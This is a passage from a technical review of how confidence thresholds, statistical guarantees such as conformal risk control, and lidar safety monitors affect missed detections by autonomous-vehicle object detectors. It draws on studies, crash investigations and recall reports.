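When the scores vary little, the tracker almost always confirms the truck at the lower threshold and almost never at the higher one. When they vary more, the choice of threshold matters less, but the tracker doesn't reliably confirm the truck at either threshold. In practice, the average score usually rises as the car gets closer, so the misses often end on their own, but they may not end while the car still has enough distance to stop.

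### Deriving a miss limit from a safety objective

Engineers can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate how often the detector may miss. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network checks camera images for no-entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if they are approaching a restricted area.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. With a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. It covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, and the system uses 12 images to make its decision.

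Pai derives the limit in four steps.

1. A faulty warning counts as a minor hazard, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the hazard, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After an adjustment for an average of two signs per flight, the detector may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
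3. The system confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection. If the images are independent, the detector meets the objective as long as it misses the sign in no more than 12.4 per cent of them.
4. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 10 per cent, to leave a margin.

The limit on missed detections depends on how many hits the confirmation rule requires. Requiring five hits instead of six would allow misses in about 17 per cent of images, while requiring seven would allow only about 9 per cent. However, requiring fewer hits also makes false alarms more likely to be confirmed.

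For a given detector, the miss limit also restricts the threshold t, because an engineer can reject any value of t that raises the miss rate above 10 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that the detector's misses are independent from one image to the next. If they are, then with a miss rate of 10 per cent per image the system fails to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the objective. If the detector instead misses a given sign either in every image or in none, the system fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

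Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for checking it, and that developers must test the finished system on realistic sequences. The sequence test is essential because a detector can meet the 10 per cent limit on separate images and still fall far short of the safety objective.

Testing the per-image limit alone takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Frames from the same approach to a sign would not count as independent.

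The calculation covers only missed signs, and it treats the pilots as the main protection. A driverless car has no pilot, and missing a truck is more than a minor hazard, so the car's objective would have to be much stricter.

### Confidence during an approach

Vassilev and colleagues, who work at or with the US standards institute NIST, tested whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. Most tests took place in the driving simulator CARLA, with a car approaching the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). The researchers combined five camera detectors trained on COCO photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR.

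For each image, the researchers set any score below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five results. The car was in a safe state if this average reached 0.75 before the stopping distance of 25.55 metres and then stayed at or above 0.75.

The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added more severe weather, altered signs and other obstacles. Many scenarios caused no problem, but fog and a low sun worsened the scores most. In the study, sensitivity means how strongly the detectors disagree and react to such conditions. The threshold stayed at 0.75 throughout.

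In several cases the average reached 0.75 far too late.

| Test | Stopping distance | Average score there | Distance when the average reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: ambulance partly hides the sign, clear weather | 25.55 m | About 0 | About 13.6 m |
| Simulation: same ambulance, rain at night | 25.55 m | Close to 0 | About 12.6 m |
| Simulation: altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 25.55 m | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
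| Real car at 25 mph: person partly hides the sign | 19 m | 0 | About 13 m |

In the real test, a human drove the car. If the software had been driving and had begun to react only 13 metres from the sign, the car would have travelled 11.2 metres during a one-second reaction time. Even with hard braking over the last 1.8 metres, it would have passed the sign at about 22 mph. A tracker could not have helped, because it had no earlier detection to carry forward.

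The other real test, at about 10 mph, produced a different failure. A person again stood partly in front of the sign. The average score passed 0.75 at 28 metres and stayed high until the car was about 10 metres away. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 and did not recover to 0.75 until the car was about 7 metres away. The car needed 6 metres to stop.

Vassilev and colleagues call the missed detection unsafe because it could make the software stop braking. A tracker might well have kept track of the sign through the gap, since the sign was stationary and had been in view for 18 metres. At 10 mph, the car covers the 3 metres between losing the sign and detecting it again in about 0.7 seconds, or seven scans at ten scans per second. The driver slowed to around 5 mph during the approach, so the gap may have lasted up to twice as long.

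Averaging makes the test strict. If four detectors score the sign at 0.90 and the fifth scores it below 0.20, which counts as zero, the average is 0.72. That is below the 0.75 threshold, so the sign fails even though four of the five detectors found it. The researchers chose 0.75 to reduce false alarms and do not present it as a general safety limit.

In one simulated case, the result depended on that choice. A tree partly covered the sign in heavy rain and fog, and the average was about 0.70 at the stopping distance. A threshold of 0.65 would have counted the sign as detected at that point. However, the average later rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and immediately fell well below it, so a lower threshold might not have made the detection stable.

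The study covers one type of object and only two drives with a real car. CARLA's weather is simplified and its camera images have no motion blur, so the distances in the table are not reliable estimates for other vehicles. The real drives do confirm that confidence can fall during an approach.

Tests of complete vehicles also show inconsistent results. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reports track tests of the pedestrian collision warnings in 11 vehicles at 40 km/h. Some vehicles reacted inconsistently to the same kind of pedestrian, and some took longer to detect one who was not crossing the road. Any part of the warning system could cause a late warning, so these tests do not show whether the detector or its threshold was responsible.

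### Measures that give dangerous misses more weight

Ordinary recall counts every missed object equally. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) instead weight each object by its criticality. They calculate this from the object's current distance, how close it will pass if both vehicles keep their velocity, and the time until that closest point. They later used this kind of value in the rule that recovered the bus.

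Each number x becomes a score:

k = 1 − x² / Z², with a minimum of 0

Z is a limit that the evaluator chooses, such as 30 metres for the current distance, 20 metres for the closest distance and 8 seconds for the time. The three scores then give the criticality:

criticality = 1 − (1 − k_distance) × (1 − k_path) × (1 − k_time)

For example, a car that is 24 metres away and will pass at a distance of 16 metres in six seconds has scores of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.44, and a criticality of 0.77. If any score is 1, the criticality is also 1, so a distant car on an exact collision course gets full weight even if it would take a long time to arrive.

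Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects found divided by the total criticality of all the objects, apart from small corrections for errors in their estimated position and speed. Suppose a scene contains a truck with a criticality of 0.98 and nine cars with 0.10 each. A detector that misses only the truck has an ordinary recall of 90 per cent but a weighted recall of 48 per cent. Precision can be weighted similarly, with false alarms close to the vehicle counting more because they are more likely to cause unnecessary braking.

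Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by these measures on cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a box had to be within 0.5 metres of the real car to count as correct, the ranking differed from the standard AP ranking in 567 combinations. When the box could be up to 4 metres away, it differed in 1,425.

Many of these changes involved detectors that were almost equal. In one setting with the 4-metre limit, the lidar detector REG1.6 had an AP of 0.889 and SSNREG had 0.886, but the weighted version of AP put SSNREG ahead by 0.929 to 0.926. Such small differences would rarely justify choosing one detector over the other. Like ordinary AP, the weighted version combines many values of t.

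In a 2020 conference paper that appeared online in 2025, Volk and colleagues use safe following and passing distances to decide which objects a vehicle must detect. If the detector misses one, their method estimates the impact speed of a collision with it and multiplies the score for that frame by a penalty factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

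In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and produced no false alarms. It still received a safety score of 0 because it missed a cyclist whom the car could have killed. The researchers had increased the speeds in this scene to create a possible collision.

The detectors also ranked differently on this measure. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean AP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). In a simulated motorway scene, the detector RRC found only 4 per cent of the objects, but its safety score of 0.19 was the highest of the three because it found the most objects that could lead to a collision.

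The researchers chose the penalty factors themselves, and different values could change the order. They also label scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as "good", which is generous. For a threshold sweep, such a method's list of safety-relevant objects is more useful than its final score.

### What crashes and recalls establish

A car can detect a person early and still hit them, as the best-documented fatal case shows. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

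The car's radar first registered Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. The car was travelling at roughly 40 mph, so it was then about 100 metres from the point of impact. The formula above gives a stopping distance of 40 metres on a dry road, so the car had enough room to stop.

The software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and then changed the label several times. *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The software's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

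The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. By then the car was about 21 metres from the point of impact, slightly less than its braking distance alone. Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually.

The safety driver was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019). Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the NTSB concluded an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

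These findings point to classification, tracking, prediction, disabled braking and poor supervision. They do not list a detector's confidence threshold as a cause. The crash is still relevant to threshold changes because it shows that a tracker can lose an object's history even when the sensors keep registering it. A label that switches between two classes with similar scores could cause the same loss.

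A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo more closely resembles a problem with a tuned score. In June 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles after one of them hit a utility pole in Phoenix. The software had assigned the pole a low damage score, and the map lacked a hard road edge beside it. However, a damage score differs from a confidence score, because software can detect a pole correctly and still underestimate the harm of hitting it. Lowering t would not correct that mistake.

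In May 2025, Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software in 270 vehicles after one collided with a car in Las Vegas. The company attributed the crash to a wrong prediction of the other car's movement, which is also an error made after detection.

To find out whether a small change in t would have prevented a crash, investigators would need the candidate boxes from the seconds before impact, including those the software discarded. They could then replay the recording at several thresholds and check whether the tracker would have confirmed the object while the car still had room to stop.

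## Can a threshold be chosen with a statistical guarantee?

Engineers can choose the threshold t so that the average miss rate stays within a stated limit, but the guarantee applies only to images like the ones they used to choose t. It also does not limit the chance of missing any particular truck. The limits in published tests are loose, and the main study of driving in bad weather allows the detector to miss a fifth of all objects.

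### What a test without misses can prove

The simplest evidence is a test in which the detector finds every object. If the true miss rate is p and the n test objects are independent of each other, the chance of finding all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n,

upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

The Intel Labs test contained 3,046 objects. Finding all of them would have given an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the miss rate, but PointPillars missed some at every threshold. Its 18 misses at t = 0.1 give a bound of about 0.9 per cent, and its 34 misses at t = 0.3 give a bound of about 1.5 per cent.

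Those figures are too optimistic because the objects were not independent. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that frames from one recording share the same objects, weather and road. A second frame of the same truck therefore adds little evidence. If the 3,046 boxes belonged to 300 vehicles, each visible in about ten frames, a perfect result would support a bound of 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

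Patel and Jung therefore count each recording as one unit unless someone has shown that its frames are independent. They choose a threshold on one set of recordings and test it on another. They allow a 5 per cent chance of error in the first step and 2.5 per cent in the second. The table shows how many recordings each step needs if none of them contains an error.

| Limit on the error rate | Recordings to choose the threshold | Recordings to test it |
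|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 3.7 million |

The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, and KITTI's has 45 drives. Neither is large enough to establish a limit of 1 per cent. A fleet that collected 1,000 independent encounters a day would need more than eight years to reach 3 million. A single miss would raise the number required by more than half, because the bound is about 4.7 / n with one miss and about 3 / n with none.

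A test with no misses would remain valid if the threshold t were later lowered, since lowering it only adds boxes, but not if t were raised or the network's weights were changed.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Detectors miss objects, so engineers need a method that allows for some misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works with any trained network and makes no assumption about how the network's scores are distributed. Applying it to a confidence threshold takes five steps.

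1. Choose a budget α, the largest acceptable average miss fraction, before looking at any results.
2. Collect n labelled images from outside the training data. Run the detector on them once with a very low threshold and save the boxes.
3. For each possible t, work out the fraction of objects missed in each image, and average these fractions over the n images. Call the average R(t).
4. Choose the largest t for which n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.
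5. Use that t, unchanged, on new images.

With 99 images and a budget of 0.20, the condition in step 4 becomes 0.99 × R(t) + 0.01 ≤ 0.20. The engineer can raise t until the detector misses an average of about 19.2 per cent of the objects in the 99 images.

The term 1/(n + 1) accounts for the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in the next image. Even then, the average miss fraction over all n + 1 images stays within the budget. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss fraction is also within the budget.

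The correction matters most when the budget is small or there are few images.

| Budget | Highest average miss fraction allowed, 99 images | Highest average miss fraction allowed, 999 images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | Impossible | 0% |

Conformal risk control needs at least 999 images for a budget of 0.1 per cent, compared with 2,995 recordings in the earlier table. It needs less data because its guarantee is weaker, limiting the average loss without providing 95 per cent confidence in the chosen threshold.

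The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the miss fraction. The confidence threshold meets this condition, but the NMS limit may not, because changing it can recover one car and delete another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the real error can be almost as high as the maximum of the error measure. They fix this by assigning each setting the worst result found at that setting or any more cautious one, which usually leads to a more cautious choice.

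### What the guarantee leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guaranteed average is taken over the random choice of both the images used to set t and the new image. An engineer sets t only once, so an unlucky set of images can lead to a threshold that exceeds the budget.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to recognise which of 80 kinds of object appear in COCO photographs, with a budget of 10 per cent and 4,000 images to set the threshold. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss fraction averaged 9.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Because the average was so close to the budget, nearly half of the splits probably exceeded it. A related method called Learn then Test, which Patel and Jung use, limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose miss fraction exceeds the budget to a stated value such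 as 5 per cent.

A guarantee for each individual image would be more useful to a vehicle, but Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose one object in 20 is a truck, and the detector misses every truck and 10 per cent of everything else. If the trucks are spread evenly over the images, the average miss fraction is 14.5 per cent, which is within a budget of 20 per cent.

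How much a missed truck counts also depends on how many objects are in the image, because the method averages over images. Missing the truck adds 50 percentage points to the miss fraction of an image with two objects and 5 to that of an image with 20. Andéol and colleagues mention averaging over objects as an alternative, but prefer averaging over images because it gives more freedom in defining the error.

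Their own definition of the error is lenient. To set t, they check only whether the detector keeps at least as many boxes as there are real objects, wherever those boxes are, so a phantom box can make up for a missed truck. A later step enlarges the boxes until they cover the real objects often enough.

That step can hide a poor detector. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated the experiment and found that the published software put boxes in the wrong places when it processed several images at once, and AP fell from 45.1 to 10.7. In a smaller run with this fault, the method stretched the boxes by a factor of 4.7, compared with 1.2 without the fault. Boxes that large could be of little use to a planner.

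Conformal risk control also leaves no safety margin in t, because it picks the highest threshold that the budget allows. If conversion to 8 bits then lowers the scores, as it did for the ship detector, more objects fall below t and the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers would have to repeat the procedure with the converted network.

### A 20 per cent budget in fog and at night

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, by Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, tests what happens when the weather changes. The researchers left the camera detector YOLOv8x unchanged and chose t by conformal risk control, with a budget of 20 per cent. They counted an object as found only if a box of a similar class overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, so confusing a car with a truck did not count as a miss.

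The experiments used BDD100K and DAWN. DAWN contains real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow, with only about 190 to 260 usable images for each kind of weather.

| How the researchers set t | Where they tested it | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all weather | Fog, DAWN | 25.1% | Not given |
| Separate threshold for each kind of weather | All four kinds, DAWN | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
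| Threshold from clear days | Night, BDD100K | 28–36% | Not given |
| Separate thresholds for night conditions | Night, BDD100K | Within 20% | 43–117 |

When the researchers repeated the test with 200 random splits of the images, the single threshold exceeded the budget in fog 98 per cent of the time, so chance does not explain the result. The result is consistent with the theory, because fog images are not a random sample of the mixed images used to set the threshold.

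Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within budget, but at night they produced too many false alarms for any planner to work with. At ten images a second, 430 to 1,170 false alarms would reach the tracker every second. One likely reason is that this detector misses 11 to 18 per cent of objects at any threshold, which already uses up most of the budget. Because of those misses, no threshold could bring it within a budget of 10 per cent.

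A vehicle with a separate threshold for each driving condition also has to identify the current condition. The researchers tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators could not reliably detect fog.

Earlier attempts to reuse a threshold in new conditions had similar trouble. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, tuned a threshold for each class on one collection of driving images and tested the detector on another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that a version of Faster R-CNN then missed 58.1 per cent of the objects, while only 13.2 per cent of its detections were wrong. A lower threshold might have balanced missed objects and false detections better on the new images.

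Oksuz and colleagues also let the detector reject a whole image if even its three most confident boxes are too uncertain. This could flag a scene in which a faintly detected truck is the only object. It would help less on a busy street, where three clearly visible cars would make the image acceptable and the truck could still fall below its threshold.

Correcting the scores does not solve the problem either. Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's scores and tested it on street images with artificial fog. The correction reduced the gap between score and box quality from 18.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the boxes were still less accurate than in clear images.

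Patel and Jung found a comparable effect with lidar. They trained four PointPillars networks and rejected a detection if the networks disagreed too much about it. They chose the threshold for disagreement in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections below 10 per cent, and set no limit on misses. In rain, the share of wrong detections rose from 9 to 17 per cent. The usual measure of how well the networks' agreement separates right from wrong detections did not get worse, so an engineer who checked only that measure would not have noticed the rise.

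Some thresholds stayed within a stricter limit of 1 per cent after conditions changed, but they kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. A detector that reports almost nothing makes few false reports, so Patel and Jung call for a second limit, on missed objects.

The lidar evidence is weaker than it first appears. Of the researchers' 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they treated frames as independent, but only five were when they treated recordings as independent instead. None of those five showed a threshold failing. The rain recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

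### Setting a price on a miss

If the user sets a miss budget, that budget determines the number of false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal propose that the user instead choose λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

In the earlier cost rule, λ takes the place of the ratio C_FN / C_FP. A box with a probability p of being a real object is then worth keeping when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

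| λ | Keep a box if its probability of being real is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.8 (matches the best F1) | 36% |
| 6.2 (matches the best F2) | 14% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The two F-score rows come from the study's BDD100K training images. They imply that a developer who picks the threshold with the best F1 accepts fewer than two false alarms to avoid one miss, a rate few people would choose for a truck directly ahead.

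The rule needs a reliable value for p. The researchers estimate p with a separate model, a large set of decision trees that uses 68 properties of each box, including its score, size, position and overlap with stronger boxes. They fitted the trees to 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 images. On other BDD100K images, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.11 percentage points.

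In fog, the estimates were too low. Among boxes with an estimated probability of about 9.1 per cent, 17 per cent were real. With λ = 10, the rule would therefore discard some boxes worth keeping. The cutoff is also as sharp as before.

The researchers also checked whether separate thresholds for each kind of weather would lower the total cost at a given λ. They made almost no difference, with costs 0.98 to 1.03 times those of a single threshold. Separate thresholds can therefore bring misses back within budget without improving the overall balance of errors.

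Much of the evaluation is still planned. The study does not yet report its main comparison, between the cost of the new rule and that of one ordinary threshold. The rule also has no guaranteed miss rate yet. The researchers intend to add one by applying conformal risk control to λ. The vehicle would then use the higher of the user's λ and the λ that gives the guarantee. The researchers also plan to correct the probabilities for fog and to test a smaller detector.

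### Is such a budget strict enough for a vehicle?

Pettersen and Zhu (2026) write in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* that the industry has no standard safety thresholds for detection in bad weather, so there is no agreed limit to compare these results with. They added simulated weather and lighting effects to 100 images and increased the strength until each detector's result first changed. On average, this happened at 72 per cent of full strength for Faster R-CNN and about 43 per cent for the YOLO models. They caution that a detector may fail in moderate fog and recover in denser fog, so passing a test at one strength proves little about the others.

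A rough comparison comes from the aircraft example, in which Pai limited misses in single images to 10 per cent. If the miss rate were 20 per cent, his system would fail to confirm about 39 signs in 10,000, roughly 20 times the permitted rate, even if the images were independent.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the weather study because the study's 20 per cent covers all annotated objects, including small and distant ones, and nearby vehicles are easier to detect. In the Intel Labs zone, PointPillars missed only 1.1 per cent of objects at t = 0.3.

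Engineers could set a much stricter error limit for safety-relevant objects alone, since conformal risk control works with any error measure that meets its conditions. They would have to leave out images without such objects, which would otherwise count as error-free and lower the average error. None of the detection studies above reports such a limit.

Defenders of statistical guarantees reply that the detector does not have to be safe on its own. Patel and Jung stress that tracking, the combination of several sensors, and planning come between a detector's error and a dangerous manoeuvre. In their view, the vehicle manufacturer should divide the acceptable risk among these parts and the detector. If the detector exceeds its share in rain, the manufacturer can add protection elsewhere or restrict where and when the vehicle drives.

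The reply is convincing only if the other parts work when the detector fails. Fog can last for many minutes and lower the scores in every frame, so a rule that waits for three hits in five frames may not help. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence about the whole system in fog, and the 3/n bound applies there too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system overlooks fewer than one truck in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent encounters with trucks in fog, with no misses.

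## Can other designs make the exact threshold matter less?

A second check on the detector's output can make the exact value of t matter much less. When Buerkle and colleagues added such a check to PointPillars, the combined system missed the same number of objects at every threshold they tried. But the check has its own cutoffs, and its results come from the same validation frames as the truck.

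### How the Intel Labs monitor works

The check is a monitor, a program that runs alongside the detector and looks for objects missing from the detector's list. It only has to establish that something is blocking part of the road, without naming the object or measuring it accurately.

1. The software arranges the lidar points as an image with one pixel per measurement and the lowest laser beam in the bottom row. If two points fall on the same pixel, it keeps the nearer one.
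2. It works up each column from the road and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. A slope of more than 5 degrees marks the start of an obstacle.
3. Each point gets an obstacle score from 0 to 1. Points at road level score 0, as do points high enough for the car to pass underneath. Points well above the road but below that ceiling score 1. In between, the score depends on the slope.
4. Two neural networks also score each point. One is a simplified relative of PointPillars and estimates from the lidar data whether an object occupies each 32-centimetre square of ground. The other labels the pixels of a camera image as road, car, sky and so on.
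5. A set of rules combines the three scores and decides which points to keep.
6. The remaining points form an occupancy grid, a map from above that marks which cells contain an obstacle. The software compares this grid with the detector's boxes and corrects the object list where the two disagree.

The rules in step 5 are as follows.

| Obstacle score | Lidar network's score | Camera network's score | Decision |
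|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Any | Any | Keep |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Any | Keep |
| Above 0.5 | Any | Above 0.9 | Keep |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.7 | Keep |
| All other cases | | | Remove |

The networks cannot remove a point with an obstacle score above 0.9 and can only add points from the ambiguous range between 0.5 and 0.9. The back of a truck is a steep surface well above the road, so most of its points should score close to 1 whatever confidence PointPillars gives the truck. The monitor can therefore recover an object for which the detector produced no box, which the criticality-based keep rule cannot do.

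### Four misses at every threshold

The table compares the detector with and without the monitor on the 3,046 objects in the Intel Labs zone.

| t | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor | False alarms, detector alone | False alarms with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 115 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 9 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0 | 58 |

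The monitor also missed four objects when it ran without PointPillars, and it produced 59 false alarms. In this test, the detector therefore found no relevant object that the monitor had missed, so the number of misses does not change with t.

The threshold still affects what information the planner receives. At t = 0.8, 538 of the objects come only from the monitor. For these, the planner receives the occupied cells but not the type of object, such as truck or cyclist, which would help to predict its movement.

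If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total with the monitor falls from 215 at t = 0.1 to 94 at t = 0.8. Without the monitor, the lowest total was 295, at t = 0.2. Adding the monitor moves the best tested threshold from near the bottom of the range to the top. The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted a group of neighbouring occupied cells as one false alarm for the monitor but counted individual boxes for the detector.

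Many of the monitor's false alarms came from real things that do not block the road, such as roadside plants, overhanging branches and spray behind a car. Others came from errors in the map.

According to Buerkle and colleagues, all four missed objects were heavily hidden, with at least one detected car in between. They conclude that the misses had no effect on safety. That is plausible for these scans, although a hidden car can pull out a moment later.

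### Cutoffs inside the monitor

The monitor's own settings involve a steep trade-off between misses and false alarms. With the height and slope filter alone, a cutoff of 0.9 gave 15 misses and 41 false alarms, while a cutoff of 0.5 gave 4 misses and 539 false alarms. The researchers did not publish results for cutoffs in between or for other slope limits, so it is unknown whether a small change in one of these settings could make the monitor miss a prominent object.

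With the two networks, the monitor had both few misses and few false alarms. Adding the lidar network reduced the misses from 15 to 9, and adding the camera network reduced them to 4. The networks cannot make the monitor miss more objects than the height filter does alone, but 11 of the objects it found depended on them. The lidar network also resembles PointPillars and was trained on the same frames, so it and PointPillars may fail on the same objects.

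Buerkle and colleagues write that the 5-degree limit gave robust results and that their combination of rules worked best in their experiments. They used the training frames only to train networks, so they apparently chose the limit and the combination using the same validation frames that produced the final figures. If so, the monitor would probably do somewhat worse on new roads.

The design also assumes that the lidar measures every relevant object that isn't hidden. In the Lyft data, more than 99.8 per cent of the relevant objects contained more than two lidar points, and the few without any points were completely hidden. This supports the assumption for that dataset, but not for thick fog. A lidar failure would affect both the detector and the monitor, and the researchers recommend adding other types of sensor.

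Four misses among 3,046 objects is a miss rate of 0.13 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is about 9.2/n with four misses, compared with 3/n with none, so the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent even if all the objects were independent. If the 3,046 boxes showed only 300 vehicles and all four misses were of the same car, the bound would be about 1.6 per cent.

Other monitors estimate when a detector is likely to have missed something. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a detector has missed a person. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector's internal activity over several scans, and it separated failures from successes better than a matched monitor that used one scan. Neither approach requires changing the detector's weights. But a yes-or-no warning requires another cutoff, and if the warning didn't include a location, the planner could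 do little except slow down.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates such monitors for aircraft landing with three measures: the share of dangerous images the monitor catches, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it wrongly rejects. Wrong rejections matter in cars too, because a monitor that keeps braking for harmless objects such as bushes makes the car unusable.

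### A detector whose limits engineers can calculate

If a monitor uses only geometry, engineers can prove what it will detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for part of Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm without a neural network.

Like the Intel Labs filter, the algorithm works up each column of lidar points and calculates the slope between neighbours. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm treats the upper point and everything above it in that column as an obstacle.

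Whether it detects an obstacle depends on where the laser beams land. A beam that points downwards at an angle ξ, from a sensor mounted at height H, has this height at distance D:

beam height = H − D × tan(ξ)

Suppose the sensor is 2.18 metres above the road and the beams are half a degree apart. At 30 metres, a beam angled 4 degrees downward is 8 centimetres above the road, and the next beam up is 35 centimetres above the road. The next beam down has already hit the ground. An upright obstacle at least 35 centimetres tall therefore reflects two beams.

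If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the algorithm is certain to detect it. The slope between consecutive points goes from 0 degrees on flat ground to 90 degrees on the obstacle in two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree limit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only when the slope from the last ground point is steep enough.

The researchers extended the proof to leaning surfaces, obstacles with a gap underneath and sloping roads, and calculated how far measurement errors can distort the slope. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the minimum obstacle height at which detection is guaranteed was under half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

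The proof rests on three conditions:

- Every beam that hits a solid surface must return a measurable reflection. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. This excludes the first 6.7 metres around the sensor, which extra lidars lower on the vehicle could cover.

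This detector has settings too, but their effect is predictable. Raising the slope limit from 10 to 15 degrees would make it miss surfaces that lean between those angles and some obstacles hit by a single beam, but could not make it miss a truck whose upright rear reflects two beams. Nobody can work out in advance which objects a neural network will stop detecting when t is raised.

The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground. Depth Clustering then groups the points into objects and filters out noise. The evidence for the complete program comes from tests by Bansal and colleagues on 16 clear-weather recordings from the Waymo dataset, which contained 7,565 annotated obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 of them and flagged 163 as possible misses.

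The researchers inspected the 163 cases by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They blamed 153 on annotations that were too large or in the wrong place, and the other ten on the program splitting the same vehicle into two boxes in successive frames. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers who judged the cases had also analysed the algorithm. If each recording counts as one unit, as Patel and Jung recommend, 16 recordings without a miss only show that fewer than about 17 per cent of such recordings would contain one.

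### Braking when the two lists disagree

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, then used Depth Clustering as a monitor. If it finds an obstacle that the neural network missed, and the two could collide before the car can stop, the software applies the brakes. As long as the conditions of the proof hold, the car avoids every stationary obstacle of at least a stated height if its speed stays below

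v = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

Here a is the car's deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance within which it must stop. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit in the researchers' simulation was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

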